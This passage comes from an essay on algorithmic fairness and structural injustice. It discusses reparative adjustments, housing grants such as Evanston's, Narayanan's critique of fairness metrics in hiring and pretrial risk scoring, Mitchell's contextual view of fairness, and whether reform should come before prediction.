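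The proposal corrects for mismeasured labels, since Amazon's records probably understated how good some women were, and also compensates for injustice that reduced people's skills. Davis and colleagues do not specify how large either adjustment should be.

They also use "reparation" in an unusual way. It normally means that a wrongdoer compensates a victim, and structural injustice often has no identifiable wrongdoer. They acknowledge that Young and others resisted extending the term for this reason, but reply that limiting redress to clear cases of individual wrongdoing would leave out most of the harm.

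*Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022) brings the idea closer to ordinary reparations. It examines American mortgage lending, where governments and lenders excluded black families from home ownership for decades. Using historical census data and recent mortgage records, it shows how this exclusion left racial groups with different levels of wealth, which lending algorithms then treat as a neutral fact about each applicant. It also estimates the cost of redressing the harm through housing reparations. The remedy would benefit black borrowers disadvantaged by this history, and the evidence for it is the documented exclusion and its effect on wealth.

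Money can correct this disadvantage without distorting the prediction. Suppose a lender requires a 10% deposit on a $300,000 home, and a family has saved $12,000. If the lender accepted a 4% deposit, the family would owe $288,000, which is more than the home would be worth after a 5% fall in price. An $18,000 grant would let the family meet the usual requirement and owe $270,000. The lender, using the same predictor, would approve the loan because the family's finances had improved.

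Any such scheme needs rules for who qualifies. In 2021, Evanston, Illinois, approved housing grants of up to $25,000 for black people who had lived in the city as adults between 1919 and 1969, and for their direct descendants. These conditions tie each payment to a place and period of known discrimination, so the city does not have to estimate how each applicant would have fared without that discrimination. Opponents still brought a constitutional challenge in 2024.

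### Whether fairness metrics distract from reform

All these writers worry that adjusting a predictor will make an unjust institution look acceptable. Narayanan (2025) develops this concern in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, where he calls fairness metrics "a bandage for a bandage". He is a computer scientist who had worked on these metrics for years, including in the textbook he wrote with Barocas and Hardt.

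Hiring is his main example. Employers often have no reliable way to tell who will do a job well. Some buy software that scores applicants on recorded video interviews or simple games, which saves money and hides the problem. The vendor then advertises that the software has passed a bias audit. Journalists who tested one such product found that digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses to a video greatly raised its score. A bias audit would not necessarily detect this, because a tool that scored people at random would satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity.

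Narayanan thinks such tools harm applicants even if they treat every race and sex alike, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. Employers use the tools mostly for jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. A metric that compares groups within one system cannot detect that difference in treatment, although it would be wrong under Anderson's theory.

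He is more cautious about whether metrics make injustice worse. Many scholars claim that small improvements prevent deeper reform, but he grants that this is hard to test because nobody can observe what an institution would have done without the metric. The relevant cases are ambiguous. New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by half between 2015 and 2018 as the state brought in risk scores, so the scores did not prevent a large reform there. But the state also nearly eliminated cash bail in those years, and other research has found that risk scores do little to reduce detention. In Amsterdam, the bias figures gave the city a reason to stop using Smart Check, but it then returned to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased.

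Narayanan's chapter appears in a 2026 volume of debates on AI ethics, which also includes a chapter by the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell on what it means for an algorithm to be fair. Mitchell argues that fairness has no single ideal definition. In her view, it exists only in a particular context and with respect to something in particular, and people judge it by what happens in that situation.

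This allows more room for metrics than Narayanan's title suggests. "This speech recogniser is fair" may mean little by itself, but "this recogniser makes errors equally often for black and white callers to an emergency line" is a meaningful claim about something that matters to the callers. Narayanan could accept that example, since he values metrics as warning signs and credits campaigners with getting some discriminatory systems changed or withdrawn. The remaining disagreement seems to be about how often a claim about an algorithm is useful before anyone has studied the institution around it.

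Narayanan thinks it seldom is, and Kentucky's use of risk scores supports him. After the state introduced them, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Comparing the tool's error rates would not have revealed this.

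### Power, disagreement and delay

A programmer at a software vendor cannot fund schools or shorten detention. Green accepts this, and expects governments, communities and political movements to lead reforms that programmers then support. Young likewise expects more of people with more power. Narayanan adds that each broken institution needs its own reform movement, and that such movements have had mixed success.

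Developers control some important choices. They can question the label, as the developer of the health algorithm eventually did, or design a score to allocate help instead of punishment. They can also refuse to build a tool, but that may leave decisions to unaided judgement, which Mayson expected to be no fairer.

Disagreement about goals is a more serious difficulty. Green's first step is to ask whether a disparity reflects social hierarchy, and he acknowledges that defenders of ordinary metrics tend to answer no even about pretrial detention. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in the answer. Naudts (2024) draws on Young's work on democracy and proposes procedures for people to express their needs and be heard. Neither approach guarantees agreement, because residents of the same neighbourhood may differ in whether they fear crime or the police more.

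Fairness metrics do not avoid this disagreement either. In 2016, journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that researchers can devise a metric to support almost any view of how much the company should do about segregation, and that the public has to decide between those views. He thinks advocates liked metrics partly because metrics seemed to make political argument unnecessary. In his view, advocates now need to win over an American public that mostly dislikes redistribution.

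Using an algorithm makes the problem harder because someone has to state its goal in advance. Narayanan cites a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed that officials rarely agree on values before choosing a policy and instead discover what they value by choosing between specific policies. The same approach could work for algorithms. Most people couldn't say how many missed court hearings they would accept for a fairer distribution of rides, but they could choose between the two ride plans in the earlier example.

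These frameworks are most vulnerable to the objection that reform takes too long. If B's schools improved tomorrow, the five-year-olds starting in them would not apply for jobs for more than a decade, but the employer has places to fill this year. Green designed his programme to work through small, separate reforms, and recommends choosing those that are desirable, workable and politically achievable. But his procedure gives the employer no way to decide which applicants to accept in the meantime. He reserves ordinary metrics mainly for cases without a social hierarchy, so he gives the least guidance on choosing a predictor in the hardest cases. Zhang's adjusted cutoffs at least give a court a rule to apply.

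Some downstream changes can take effect quickly. The employer can let rejected applicants try again after a short course, and a court can stop detaining people for minor offences. Measuring the stakes can support such changes. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people at extremely high risk of committing a serious crime, and the scholars concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people.

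An institution can also spend money on helping more people instead of choosing them more precisely. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that this does more good under certain conditions. Suppose a city has $100,000 for grants of $500 and uses a simple rule that gives half of them to people in serious need. It can make 200 grants and reach 100 such people. If it spends $20,000 on a predictor that raises the share to 60%, it can make only 160 grants and reaches 96. The predictor would help the city reach more people in serious need only if it raised the share above 62.5%.
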